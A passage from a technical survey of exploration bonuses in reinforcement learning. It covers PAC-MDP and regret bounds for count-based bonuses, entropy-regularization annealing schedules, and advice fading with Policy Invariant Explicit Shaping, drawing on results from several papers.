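The weight is β = √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2) / (1 − γ), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and m is the maximum number of visits the algorithm counts for each action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so errors in estimating them can be larger than errors for a single reward by that factor. The logarithm makes each Hoeffding bound so unlikely to fail that the failure probabilities for all states, actions and counts up to m add up to at most δ/2.

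Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE-EB is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes"). With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the agent's policy is within a tolerance ε of the best possible value from its current state on all but a limited number of steps. That number is at most polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The bound doesn't restrict when these poor steps occur, since the agent may first reach some part of the environment very late.

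MBIE-EB's bonus never reaches zero, because once an action has m visits, the algorithm ignores further data and the bonus stays at β/√m. In the proof, m is large enough that this remainder adds at most ε/4 to any policy's value, which is why the guarantee is only for a near-optimal policy. Strehl and Littman found that a very large or infinite m worked better in practice.

The guarantee requires a great deal of exploration. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1 on returns that can't exceed 10, shrinking the remainder to the required size takes about 1.7 million visits to every action in every state. The weight β is about 32, although no reward is above 1. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) criticizes PAC-MDP methods for exploring this much and notes that researchers usually tuned the parameters in experiments, which voids the guarantee. Part of the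 exploration requirement comes from loose analysis. The bound for MBIE-EB grows as S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

### The Bayesian Exploration Bonus: near-optimal for a given prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the problems it might be facing, and updates it with each observation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) explains that this gives a principled way to decide how much to explore, which is to choose the actions with the highest expected gain under the learner's current beliefs. An exploratory action is then worth taking only if the information is likely to help the learner recover the reward it gives up in the time that remains. Computing this policy exactly is infeasible for all but very small problems.

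Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, propose an approximation that takes little computation, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). The agent plans with its average belief about the transitions and adds a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n includes the imaginary observations that the prior represents. They prove that with β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, its policy performs within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

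The bonus can shrink faster here because it needs to exceed only what the agent could gain by learning more within H steps, not the whole error in its estimate. One more observation changes the average belief about the next state by at most 2/(1 + n), summed over all next states, so the possible gain shrinks like 1/n.

Behavior that fails the PAC-MDP standard can therefore be sensible by the Bayesian one. Suppose the agent starts out treating every probability of reward from the risky arm as equally likely. After two zeros, its expected reward from the next pull is 1/4. With only one or two pulls left, it should switch to the safe arm, even though the risky arm is better. The Bayesian guarantee concerns performance averaged over the problems the prior allows, so its value depends on the quality of the prior.

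Kolter and Ng show that this trade-off is unavoidable. For any bonus that never exceeds β/nᵖ, where β is a constant and p is greater than 1/2, there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than a fixed amount ε₀ on an unlimited number of steps. Such an agent can't be PAC-MDP. The theorem covers BEB, where p = 1, but not MBIE-EB, where p = 1/2.

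The proof also uses two arms. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the safe arm always gives 3/4 − ε₀. Slud's inequality gives a lower bound on the probability that the risky arm's average reward falls far below its true mean. For p = 1, it implies that, with probability above 0.15, the average after about 64β²/3 pulls is too low by at least twice the largest allowed bonus. The agent then prefers the safe arm forever and loses ε₀ = 3/(64β) per pull on average, or about 0.05 for β = 0.9. A larger β reduces this loss but never eliminates it.

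How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. Kolter and Ng compared the two bonuses on a chain of five states in which each action had the opposite effect 20% of the time, with H = 6 and 500 runs. With β tuned for each method, BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB. The best β for both was 2.5, far below the 72 that the BEB theorem requires. Kolter and Ng describe the chain as too small for a rigorous comparison, and the theorem's worst case as rather extreme. They also found that a strong but wrong prior hurt BEB, because a strong prior counts as many observations and so shrinks the bonus before the agent has learned anything.

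### UCBVI: adding up the cost of exploration

The PAC-MDP guarantee bounds the number of poor steps but not how poor they are. Regret is a finer measure. It is the total, over all training episodes, of the difference in value between the best policy and the policy the agent used.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the regret of UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) in episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. UCBVI resembles MBIE-EB. It estimates the transitions, adds a bonus and plans backwards from the end of the episode, capping each value estimate at H, the highest possible return. The simpler of its two bonuses is 7HL/√n, where L is a logarithm of the size of the problem. With this bonus, regret over T steps grows roughly as H√(SAT).

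This rate follows from how the bonus shrinks. When the estimates are optimistic, the regret of an episode is, up to a constant and some smaller terms, the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path. Over N visits to one pair of state and action, a bonus proportional to 1/√n adds up in proportion to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is about 2√N. If the agent visits each of the SA pairs T/(SA) times, the total is 2√(SAT), and the factor H comes from the size of the bonus. Regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. Halving that loss takes four times as many episodes. A bonus of 1/n would add up to only about ln N per pair, but the argument would no longer hold because the estimates might not be optimistic.

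The better bonus replaces the worst-case H with a term based on Var, the variance of the estimated value of the next state. Its main term is √(8L · Var/n). If an action always leads to equally valuable states, this term is zero, and only smaller correction terms remain. The variances along an episode add up to no more than the variance of the whole return, which lowers the regret to roughly √(HSAT). This matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors when T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents both bonuses, with the variance removing a factor of √H.

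These constants are also far too large for practical use. With ten states, two actions, H = 10, two million steps and δ = 0.05, the simple bonus is about 1,550/√n. It stays above 10, the highest possible return, for the first 24,000 visits to each action. Until then, the estimate stays at its cap and can't help the agent choose.

### UCBVI-Shaped: guidance that fades with the bonus

A bonus that treats all unvisited states alike makes the agent explore all of them. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) let the designer supply a rough guess Ṽ(s) of the best possible value of each state. They changed UCBVI to scale the bonus by this guess, so it is roughly cṼ/√n instead of H/√n, and to clip the agent's value estimate for each state at cṼ(s).

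For some factor c ≥ 1, the true optimal value V*(s) must be at most cṼ(s) in every state at every step of the episode. The guess Ṽ can therefore be inaccurate, or even too low, as long as c makes up for it. Under this condition, the agent's estimates stay optimistic. The scaled bonus fades as visits accumulate. The clip stays, but it never pushes an estimate below the true optimal value, so it can't rule out the best policy.

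The clip lets the agent ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on the right, and going left is worth Δ less than V* even if the states that follow are valued at the designer's ceiling cṼ. After about (cṼ_max/Δ)² tries, where Ṽ_max is the designer's highest guess, the bonus for going left is too small to close that gap. The agent then stops going left and never searches the states behind that turn, which UCBVI would have to explore.

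Over T episodes, the leading term of the regret bound for UCBVI-Shaped is H · cṼ_max · √(S′AT), up to logarithms, where S′ is the number of states that the guess does not rule out. The comparable bound without a guess is H²√(SAT). Suppose H = 50, the only reward is a single 1 at the goal, the guess never exceeds 1, and c = 1.5. Then cṼ_max is at most 1.5, and it replaces a factor of H = 50 in the bound without a guess. Ruling out half the states reduces the bound by a further factor of √2. A second term depends on the number of turns like the one to the left, but it grows only logarithmically with T.

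Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three small mazes: an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor with the goal at one end. The version with both changes had the lowest regret, usually followed by clipping alone. The gain was largest in the double corridor, where the guess could rule out one whole side. The guesses were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors, so these runs measure how well the method handles noise in a good guess, not how well people can guess. Very large values of c slowed learning.

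The guarantee fails if the designer sets c too low. When cṼ(s) is below V*(s) on the best route, the clip keeps the estimate too low, however much data the agent collects. Belief reward shaping fails in a similar way when the truth is not among the critic's hypotheses. Designers need not know c in advance, though. Gupta and colleagues used an algorithm to choose among several candidate values during training, and it did about as well as the correct c, except when the correct c was large.

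### Exploring with no task reward

When there is no task reward to collect, a bonus that shrinks faster can work better. In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy for it from the data already collected. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) proposed RF-Express, an algorithm for this setting with bonuses that scale as 1/n. Its bound on the number of exploration episodes is about SAH³(ln(1/δ) + S)/ε², a factor of H lower than the best earlier bound.

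UCBVI's better bonus depends on the variance of the next state's value, which an agent without rewards can't calculate. Ménard and colleagues therefore derived a new inequality that avoids the variance and gives bonuses of order 1/n.

This does not conflict with the theorem of Kolter and Ng. In their example, the agent gives up the risky arm because the safe arm's payoff is higher than the shrunken bonus. Without rewards, the agent compares only bonuses, so it still goes where it has been least. The faster rate strengthens this preference. An action with 100 visits has ten times the bonus of one with 10,000 visits under 1/√n, but a hundred times under 1/n.

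### Do deep-learning bonuses fade this way?

None of these guarantees carries over directly to agents that learn from images, since their bonuses don't count visits. The RND bonus, for example, is the predictor network's squared error. In a simplified case where the predictor stored a separate entry for each screen and moved it a tenth of the way to the target at each visit, each visit would multiply the squared error by 0.81. The bonus would fall to 12% of its starting value after ten visits and 0.003% after fifty, when a 1/√n bonus would still be at 14%. Kolter and Ng's theorem covers bonuses that fall this fast. In a real network, screens share weights, so training on one screen changes the bonus for others, and no simple formula describes the decline.

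Some bonuses are more closely linked to counts. *PC-MLP* (Song and Sun, 2021) describes each state-action pair by a list of features φ and uses a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Σ summarizes the features that the agent's earlier policies encountered. If every pair has its own feature, Σ records how much time those policies spent at each pair, and the bonus falls as one over the square root of that amount. The elliptical bonus in E3B has a similar form without the square root, so in the same special case it falls as 1/n, where n is the number of visits. E3B's bonus resets every episode, so n counts only visits in the current one.

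*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) plots how two such bonuses change over training on four tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. The first is E3B's episodic bonus, which measures novelty within the current episode. It is multiplied by a global bonus, which measures novelty against everything the agent has seen in training and is based on the difference between the RND errors of successive states. The global bonus started high, dropped sharply and then kept falling more slowly.

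The episodic bonus, by contrast, did not run out, because the record of visited states resets at the start of each episode, making every state new again. It fell at first, probably because the features it relied on were still settling. It then rose as the agent learned to find more novelty within an episode, and fell again when the agent began to earn the extrinsic reward.

These curves confirm that a global bonus fades, but they can't show whether it fades as 1/√n. They show the bonus over training time, not over visits to a given state, so they mix the fading in each state with changes in where the agent goes. In their MiniHack runs, Henaff and colleagues also divided the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which can counteract the fading, as it can for RND.

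Whether fading helps depends on what the bonus counts. Henaff and colleagues trained agents to cross rooms with deadly lava walls, using simple bonuses based on the agent's position on the map. They varied the number of maps and picked one at random for each episode. The table shows the average reward. An agent without a bonus scored close to 0.

| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
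|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Never repeated | 0.00 | 0.87 |

On a single map, there is nothing new to find at a position the agent has visited many times, but with many maps, the global bonus for a position shrinks to almost nothing on the early maps, even though the same position may lie on the way to the goal in the next one. The game's text messages, such as the one that announces an opening door, mean the same on every map. When the researchers counted these messages instead of positions, the global bonus reached 0.99 on maps that never repeated.

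In other tasks the agent needs a bonus that runs out. Suppose an agent has time to explore only one of several corridors per episode, and only one holds the reward. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so the agent has no reason to switch. A global bonus shrinks in the corridor the agent has been using, so the agent tries another. On a single fixed map of this kind, the global bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, but results varied widely between runs.

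The episodic bonus is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Suppose the agent is about to reach a goal with reward 1, with γ = 0.99, and could first visit ten new squares and walk back, which takes 20 steps. The detour lowers the goal's discounted value from 1 to 0.82 and adds about 9.6 times the weighted bonus per square. It increases the total return whenever that bonus exceeds about 0.019. This threshold is the same in every episode of training.

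The product of the two bonuses fades because the global factor shrinks, even though the episodic one does not. In a sum, the episodic bonus dominates as the global one fades. Henaff and colleagues use this to explain why the sums did no better than E3B alone across 16 MiniHack tasks. E3B multiplied by either of two global bonuses did clearly better on the median task. Henaff and colleagues measured the reward earned and did not test whether any leftover bonus kept the trained agents from the best policy.

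## What does the entropy bonus show about the speed of annealing?

An entropy bonus pays the agent for acting unpredictably. Unlike a count bonus, it does not shrink as the agent gains experience, so a designer who wants it to vanish must choose a schedule. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over actions and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log A, if all A actions are equally likely. An agent that takes action a receives the intrinsic reward −log π(a | s), so unlikely actions pay more. Researchers call the weight of this bonus the temperature and write it τ.

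Researchers can analyze the entropy bonus more precisely than novelty bonuses because it depends only on the policy's own probabilities. They can write down the best policy for every temperature τ. In a problem with one state and rewards r(a), that policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), a rule known as softmax. With many states, the same rule holds with r(a) replaced by the action's value, including all future bonuses.

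### How far the bonus pulls the policy from the optimum

Suppose the agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0.8. Softmax gives the better one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/τ)).

| Temperature τ | Probability of the better action | Reward lost | Bound τ log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.090 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.0036 | 0.035 |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.000009 | 0.014 |

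The bound comes from applying the earlier bound on the loss from any bonus to a single choice whose entropy is at most log 2. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same limit on entropy, log A for A actions, to show that the best policy under the bonus is approximately optimal for the task.

Unlike the bonus in the two-loop example, an entropy bonus causes some loss whenever τ is positive, because the reward for an action grows without limit as its probability falls. The loss shrinks smoothly as τ falls, and much faster than the bound once τ is well below the gap of 0.2 between the two actions. A temperature of a tenth of the gap already causes almost no loss. Müller and Cayci (2024) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the loss falls exponentially in 1/τ in finite problems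 generally, at a speed that depends on the problem. Earlier estimates had the loss falling only in proportion to τ.

### What a fixed temperature buys

Policy gradient algorithms change a policy step by step in the direction that raises its return. In the simplest version, the policy keeps a score θ(a) for each action and chooses action a with probability proportional to e^θ(a). In a problem with one state, each update changes the score by

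η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄),

where η is the step size and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed this rule with exact gradients, which the algorithm computes from the true rewards instead of estimating them from samples.

Without a bonus, the last part of training is slow because the changes to both scores shrink in proportion to the worse action's probability as that action becomes rare. With the two actions above and η = 0.4, the loss after t updates is roughly 1.25/t, so an initially undecided policy needs about 1,300 updates to reach a loss of 0.001, and each further halving of the loss doubles the total number of updates. Mei and colleagues prove that the loss falls as 1/t in general, and that this algorithm cannot achieve a faster rate with step sizes of at most 1.

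With a fixed positive temperature, the policy instead approaches its target exponentially fast, because the bonus keeps every action's probability above some minimum, which prevents the updates from vanishing. But the target is the softmax policy, which takes the worse action too often. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but slows the approach. In the two-action example, near the end of training, each update closes about 3% of the remaining distance between the scores and their targets at τ = 0.2, but only 0.07% at τ = 0.05. Shrinking that distance a thousandfold takes roughly 220 updates at τ = 0.2 and 9,800 at τ = 0.05.

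Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, removes the factor π(a) from the update and is less affected by this slowdown. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* shows that it converges exponentially at a fixed temperature. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the exponential convergence of ordinary policy gradient to problems too large for a table. In all these results, the agent converges to the best policy for the shaped reward, not for the task.

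### How fast to lower the temperature

Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*, separate two sources of loss. The optimization error is the gap in return, including the entropy bonus, between the current policy and the best policy for the current temperature. The bias is how far that best policy falls short of the optimal return on the task itself. A high temperature shrinks the optimization error quickly but leaves a large bias, so a good schedule keeps the two about equal.

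Sethi and colleagues study a system that moves continuously under random noise until it leaves a given region. The learner follows exact gradients in continuous time, using a method closely related to natural policy gradient. At a fixed temperature τ, the optimization error after running time s is at most proportional to τ/(e^(τs) − 1), which is about 1/s while τs is small and falls exponentially afterwards. With finitely many actions, the bias from the entropy bonus is at most proportional to τ. Fixing τ at 1/S therefore makes both errors of order 1/S, but this requires knowing the total training time S in advance. Sethi and colleagues prove that the schedule τ = 1/(s + 1) achieves the same rate without knowing S.

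With a general set of actions, such as all steering angles, their annealing rate drops to O(1/√S), up to a logarithmic factor, with the slower schedule τ = 1/√(s + 1). This is because the policy lags behind the falling temperature, and their bound for general actions divides the lag term by τ. Under 1/(s + 1), the lag and the temperature both shrink like 1/s, so the quotient never goes to zero. Under 1/√(s + 1), the lag still shrinks like 1/s but the temperature shrinks only like 1/√s, so the quotient falls as 1/√s. A constant temperature avoids the lag and, if the budget is known in advance, achieves nearly 1/S, the best rate they prove for general actions.

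Unlike those two schedules, the schedule of Mei and colleagues requires the designer to know Δ, the reward gap between the best action and the runner-up. For a problem with one state, they set τ = αΔ/log t, where α is a constant. This temperature falls slowly, but the bias is exponentially small in 1/τ, so each wrong action's probability under softmax is at most e^(−Δ/τ) = t^(−1/α) times that of the best one. With two actions, α = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the temperature is still 0.029 after a thousand updates, but the softmax policy picks the wrong action only about once in a thousand choices.

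Mei and colleagues could not prove that the policy keeps up with this schedule. Their bound on the remaining error vanishes only if the sum of the least likely action's probability over all updates grows fast enough, but that probability goes to zero as the policy nears the optimum. If the two-action policy did keep up, the probability would fall as t^(−1/α), which has a finite sum for α below 1. Mei and colleagues conjecture a rate better than 1/t in this same range, and they saw such a rate in simulations.

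A wrong guess about the gap can also slow learning. If a designer assumed a gap of 0.2 with α = 1 and the true gap was 0.02, the softmax policy would still take the worse action 20% of the time after a million updates, although each mistake would lose only 0.02 in reward. Mei and colleagues also propose training at a fixed temperature and then switching the bonus off, which gives a convergence rate of 1/t afterwards. The length of the first stage also depends on Δ, and it grows as e^(1/τ), which is about 150 at τ = 0.2 and about 500 million at τ = 0.05. Since Δ is unknown, they suggest switching when the policy stops changing.

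Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, remove the gap from the schedule by training in stages and halving the temperature τ after each. The number of updates needed to bring the loss down to ε grows as 1/εᵖ, assuming that the constant governing the speed of convergence shrinks only as τᵖ, with p at least 1. The best proven estimate of that constant shrinks much faster, but Lu and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is too pessimistic. A rough calculation for the two-action example supports p = 1, because progress there slows exponentially only when the policy is much closer to the softmax target than a stage requires.

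With p = 1, each stage is twice as long as the one before, so the temperature and the loss both fall roughly as 1/t, which is no faster than training with no bonus. The stage lengths depend on p and on a second constant in the same assumption, although Lu and colleagues describe the scheme as free of unknown constants. In their experiments, they chose both constants by trial on separate problems.

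Because the bias is exponentially small, natural policy gradient can converge much faster. Müller and Cayci prove that the total error can fall exponentially in the square root of the number of updates. The square root comes from balancing the optimization error against the bias. After k updates at a fixed temperature τ, these are roughly e^(−τk) and e^(−Δ/τ), leaving out constants. Setting τ = 1/√k turns them into e^(−√k) and e^(−Δ√k). The gap Δ affects how fast the bias falls, but the designer can set the temperature without knowing it.

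Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, studied an agent that plans with a known model of the environment and found a rate beyond which faster annealing does not help. In their bound, the temperature from k iterations ago counts only γᵏ as much as the current one. If the temperature falls more slowly than γᵗ, where t is the number of iterations, the loss falls at the same rate as the temperature. If it falls faster, the loss falls as γᵗ, as it would with no bonus. With γ = 0.99, γᵗ halves every 69 iterations. They do not recommend a particular schedule, because the amount of exploration an agent needs depends on the problem.

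### Which optimal policy the agent ends up with

Many tasks have several optimal policies, and a bonus that fades to zero can still determine which one the agent learns. If both loops in the earlier example gave a reward of 1 per step and only loop B gave a bonus, the shaped reward would favour loop B at every positive weight, however small. Annealing would then lead to loop B, even though both loops are optimal under the task reward.

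*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that an entropy bonus does not avoid this, even though it rewards an even spread over actions. In a finite problem, the best policy for temperature τ approaches a single limit as τ goes to zero. That limit is the optimal policy with the highest total entropy over the whole future, but it can be very uneven in a particular state.

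Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between two doors that lead to the same extrinsic return. Every step behind the left door has one good action, while every step behind the right door has two equally good ones. The right door therefore gives the agent an extra log 2 of entropy per step from the next step on, for a discounted total of 9 log 2. This raises the right door's shaped value by τ · 9 log 2. Softmax divides this difference by τ, so τ cancels, and the agent picks the right door 2⁹ = 512 times as often as the left at every temperature.

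Jhaveri and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the policy converges outside finite problems. Under their assumptions, the error in the estimated values is of order τ, but softmax divides those values by τ, so the error in the policy need not vanish as τ goes to zero.

Their remedy, which they call temperature decoupling, uses two temperatures. The agent computes its action values with a low temperature σ and then applies softmax to them with a higher temperature τ. Both go to zero, but σ falls faster. In the example with the doors, the right door's advantage is σ · 9 log 2, and its effect goes to zero after it is divided by τ. With σ = τ², for instance, the agent chooses the right door 65% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 52% at τ = 0.01. The probability of a worse action still goes to zero, because its disadvantage does not shrink with σ. In the limit, the agent chooses evenly among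 all optimal actions in each state.

Jhaveri and colleagues confirmed the difference in a problem with three states and two actions. In one state, ordinary annealing settled on one of two equally good actions, while the decoupled version chose each equally often. They prove convergence but give no rate, so a designer cannot tell which temperatures are low enough. For continuous actions, the proof also requires the actions with the highest estimated value to keep a minimum share of probability under a fixed reference policy, which is harder to guarantee.

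The choice among tied policies matters when people care about something the expected return leaves out. In another of their examples, one action returns 2 for certain, and another returns 4 or nothing with equal probability. Both are optimal, but only the second is risky.

With continuous actions, annealing can also fail to reach the optimal value. Suppose the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 only for exactly 0.5. At every positive temperature, the agent must spread its choices over an interval, so it picks 0.5 with probability zero and its value is 0. The value therefore stays 0 as the temperature goes to zero, although the optimal value is 1. This problem doesn't occur when value varies continuously with the action.

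### What carries over to novelty bonuses

The point about tied policies applies to any bonus, as does the split between bias and optimization error, but the convergence rates do not because they depend on entropy keeping every action's probability positive. Under a novelty bonus, the best policy can be deterministic, as in the two-loop example.

These theorems also rely on assumptions that remove the problem novelty bonuses are meant to solve. Mei and colleagues' result for many states requires training episodes to start in every state with positive probability, and Lu and colleagues assume that all starting states are equally likely. In the Doom maze, some episodes would then begin next to the goal. Mei and colleagues note that an entropy bonus doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about, so they regard it as an aid to optimization, not a satisfactory solution to exploration. The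 bonus for random behaviour is as large in a state the agent has seen a million times as in a new one.

Learning from samples is much slower than learning from exact gradients. Lu and colleagues' bound on the number of updates with sampled data grows as 1/ε^(2p+1), up to logarithms. With p = 1, reducing the loss tenfold raises the bound about a thousandfold, compared with tenfold for exact gradients. They tested the staged schedule on problems with ten actions and a million sampled rewards. When the starting policy chose every action equally often, the schedule did about as well as training without a bonus. When the starting policy almost always chose the worst action, it did better than every alternative, since the bonus helps a policy escape from such a start. A fixed temperature of 0.1 never reached the optimum.

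Evidence from neural networks is more limited. Ma (2022), in *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for the entropy of their policy in the next state. The paper compared constant temperatures with ones that shrank by a fixed factor at each update, using two simulated robots. Decay did better overall, and a high initial temperature hurt performance because the bonus outweighed the task reward. But a small constant temperature also did well.

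## What do experiments show about fixed schedules?

The convergence rates for entropy bonuses hold under conditions that neural networks rarely meet, and novelty bonuses have no comparable theory. Designers therefore choose a schedule's starting weight, shape and end point largely by trial and error.

### Four common schedules

Let t be the current training step, β₀ the starting weight and D the step at which the fade ends. The usual schedules are:

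- Linear: β = β₀(1 − t/D) until step D, then 0.
- Cosine: β = β₀(1 + cos(πt/D))/2 until step D, then 0. The weight falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end.
- Exponential: β = β₀ · 2^(−t/h), which halves the weight every h steps.
- Staircase: β = β₀ until step D, then 0. Some versions come down in several smaller steps.

The table compares the schedules for β₀ = 1. The exponential schedule halves the weight after every tenth of the run, and the staircase schedule lowers it halfway through. The 0.2 threshold comes from the two-loop example, where the task reward determines the agent's best behaviour once the weight is below that value.

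| Schedule | Weight at ¼ of the run | Weight at ¾ of the run | Average weight | Share of run below 0.2 | Share with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear over the whole run | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| Linear over the first half | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 60% | 50% |
| Cosine over the whole run | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 30% | 0% |
| Exponential | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 77% | 0% |
| Staircase | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

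A linear or cosine fade over the whole run reaches zero only at the last step, so the agent never trains on the task reward alone. An exponential fade never reaches zero, although the bonus soon becomes too small to matter in most tasks. Only a fade that ends early leaves a period of training without the bonus.

### Fading too early and fading too late

If the bonus weight is close to zero before the agent has found the extrinsic reward, the agent loses the exploration it needed. If the weight is still high near the end of training, the final policy still reflects the bonus, which is finite-budget bias. The agent also needs time to adjust after the task reward outweighs the bonus again, so the fade has to end some time before the training budget runs out.

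A simple model shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose the chance of finding the reward at any moment is proportional to the current weight, and an agent with a constant weight of 1 would find it four times per run on average. The chance of finding it at least once then depends only on the average weight. This chance is 98% for the constant weight, 86% for an average of 0.5, 63% for 0.25 and 44% for the exponential schedule. The constant weight explores best, but the task reward alone never determines the agent's behavior. With the exponential schedule it does for most of the run, but the agent fails to find that reward in more than half of runs.

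In this model, the staircase has the advantage of leaving the longest stretch with no bonus for a given average and maximum weight, because any gentler shape spreads the same total weight over more steps. But the sudden drop makes PPO's critic, the network that estimates future returns, overestimate them, because a critic trained on the shaped reward includes future bonuses in its estimates. With γ = 0.99 and a weighted bonus of 0.01 per step, those estimates are too high by about 1 when the bonus disappears.

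The model also shows that experiments have to control for the total amount of bonus. A fading weight gives less total bonus than a constant weight with the same starting value, so if the fading agent does better, the reason may be the timing or the smaller amount. To separate the two, a study needs to compare the fade with a constant weight that has the same average, using enough training runs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

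### Fading advice: Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) linearly faded out advice, an extra reward that a person or another agent gives for actions they consider good. The researchers wanted a method that accepts any advice, leaves the optimal policy unchanged and speeds up learning when the advice is good.

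An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015), seemed to do all this. The agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once the agent has learned Φ, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average, so the agent receives the advice in potential-based form.

The flaw is in the last step. Shaping lowers the value of each action by its potential, and here the potential differs between actions, so the agent has to add it back before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential needed adding back, so an agent that started with Φ = 0 could skip the correction. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is true only for the first step, and that afterwards the agent must add back the current potential.

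Without that correction, the agent ranks actions by their task value plus the value of all the advice that follows, as if it were training with a bonus that never fades. If two actions have task values of 1.0 and 0.9, and the advice adds 0.5 to the worse one, the agent prefers the worse action, 1.4 to 1.0.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when the researchers raised the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.5. Agents that added back the current potential did settle on it, but when given good advice they learned more slowly than agents given none. The advice was always positive, so the potential kept falling, and the amount the agent added back was more negative than the potential that had shaped its earlier rewards. The correction therefore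 penalized the actions that the advice favoured.

Their alternative, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the task reward. The agent learns the task values Q from the extrinsic reward alone and learns Φ separately from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. (The minus sign is there because Φ carries the advice with its sign reversed.) After C episodes the agent acts on its task values only.

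This differs from annealing a bonus inside the reward. In the two-loop example, a PIES agent would leave loop B as soon as ξ fell below 0.2, because its estimate of the loop's task reward never included the bonus. But the agents learned with SARSA, so their task values still reflect behaviour influenced by the advice until ξ reaches zero and the estimates catch up.

In the small grid, PIES found the optimal policy even with bad advice, and learned somewhat faster than plain SARSA with good advice. It also learned faster than plain SARSA in a 20-by-20 grid, where the advice was to move right or down, and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Behboudian and colleagues averaged 50 runs on the grids and 30 on the cart, and plotted the standard error.

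One weakness of these tests is how the researchers chose C. In the small grid they tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50, and reported the best value for each kind of advice, which was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, the two ends of the range. The weights add up to 3 over the whole fade when C is 5 and to 25.5 when C is 50, so C changes the total amount of advice as well as the speed of the fade. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't pick C this way. The researchers also didn't test PIES with a constant weight, so the results can't show that fading good advice was better than keeping it.

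### The same fade on Montezuma's Revenge

Plain SARSA could learn all of those tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without a bonus makes little progress, so losing the bonus too early does much more harm. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried the PIES fade on an RND bonus in that game.

The researchers adapted PIES in two ways. They lowered the weight after every training iteration instead of every episode, because they trained many copies of the game in parallel and episode lengths varied greatly. They also applied the weight to the bonus itself and included the faded bonus in the reward that PPO trained on. This removes the separation between task values and advice that protects the original PIES agent. The weight fell by 1/15,000 per iteration and reached zero halfway through training, a point chosen to leave time both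 to explore with the bonus and to settle on a policy without it.

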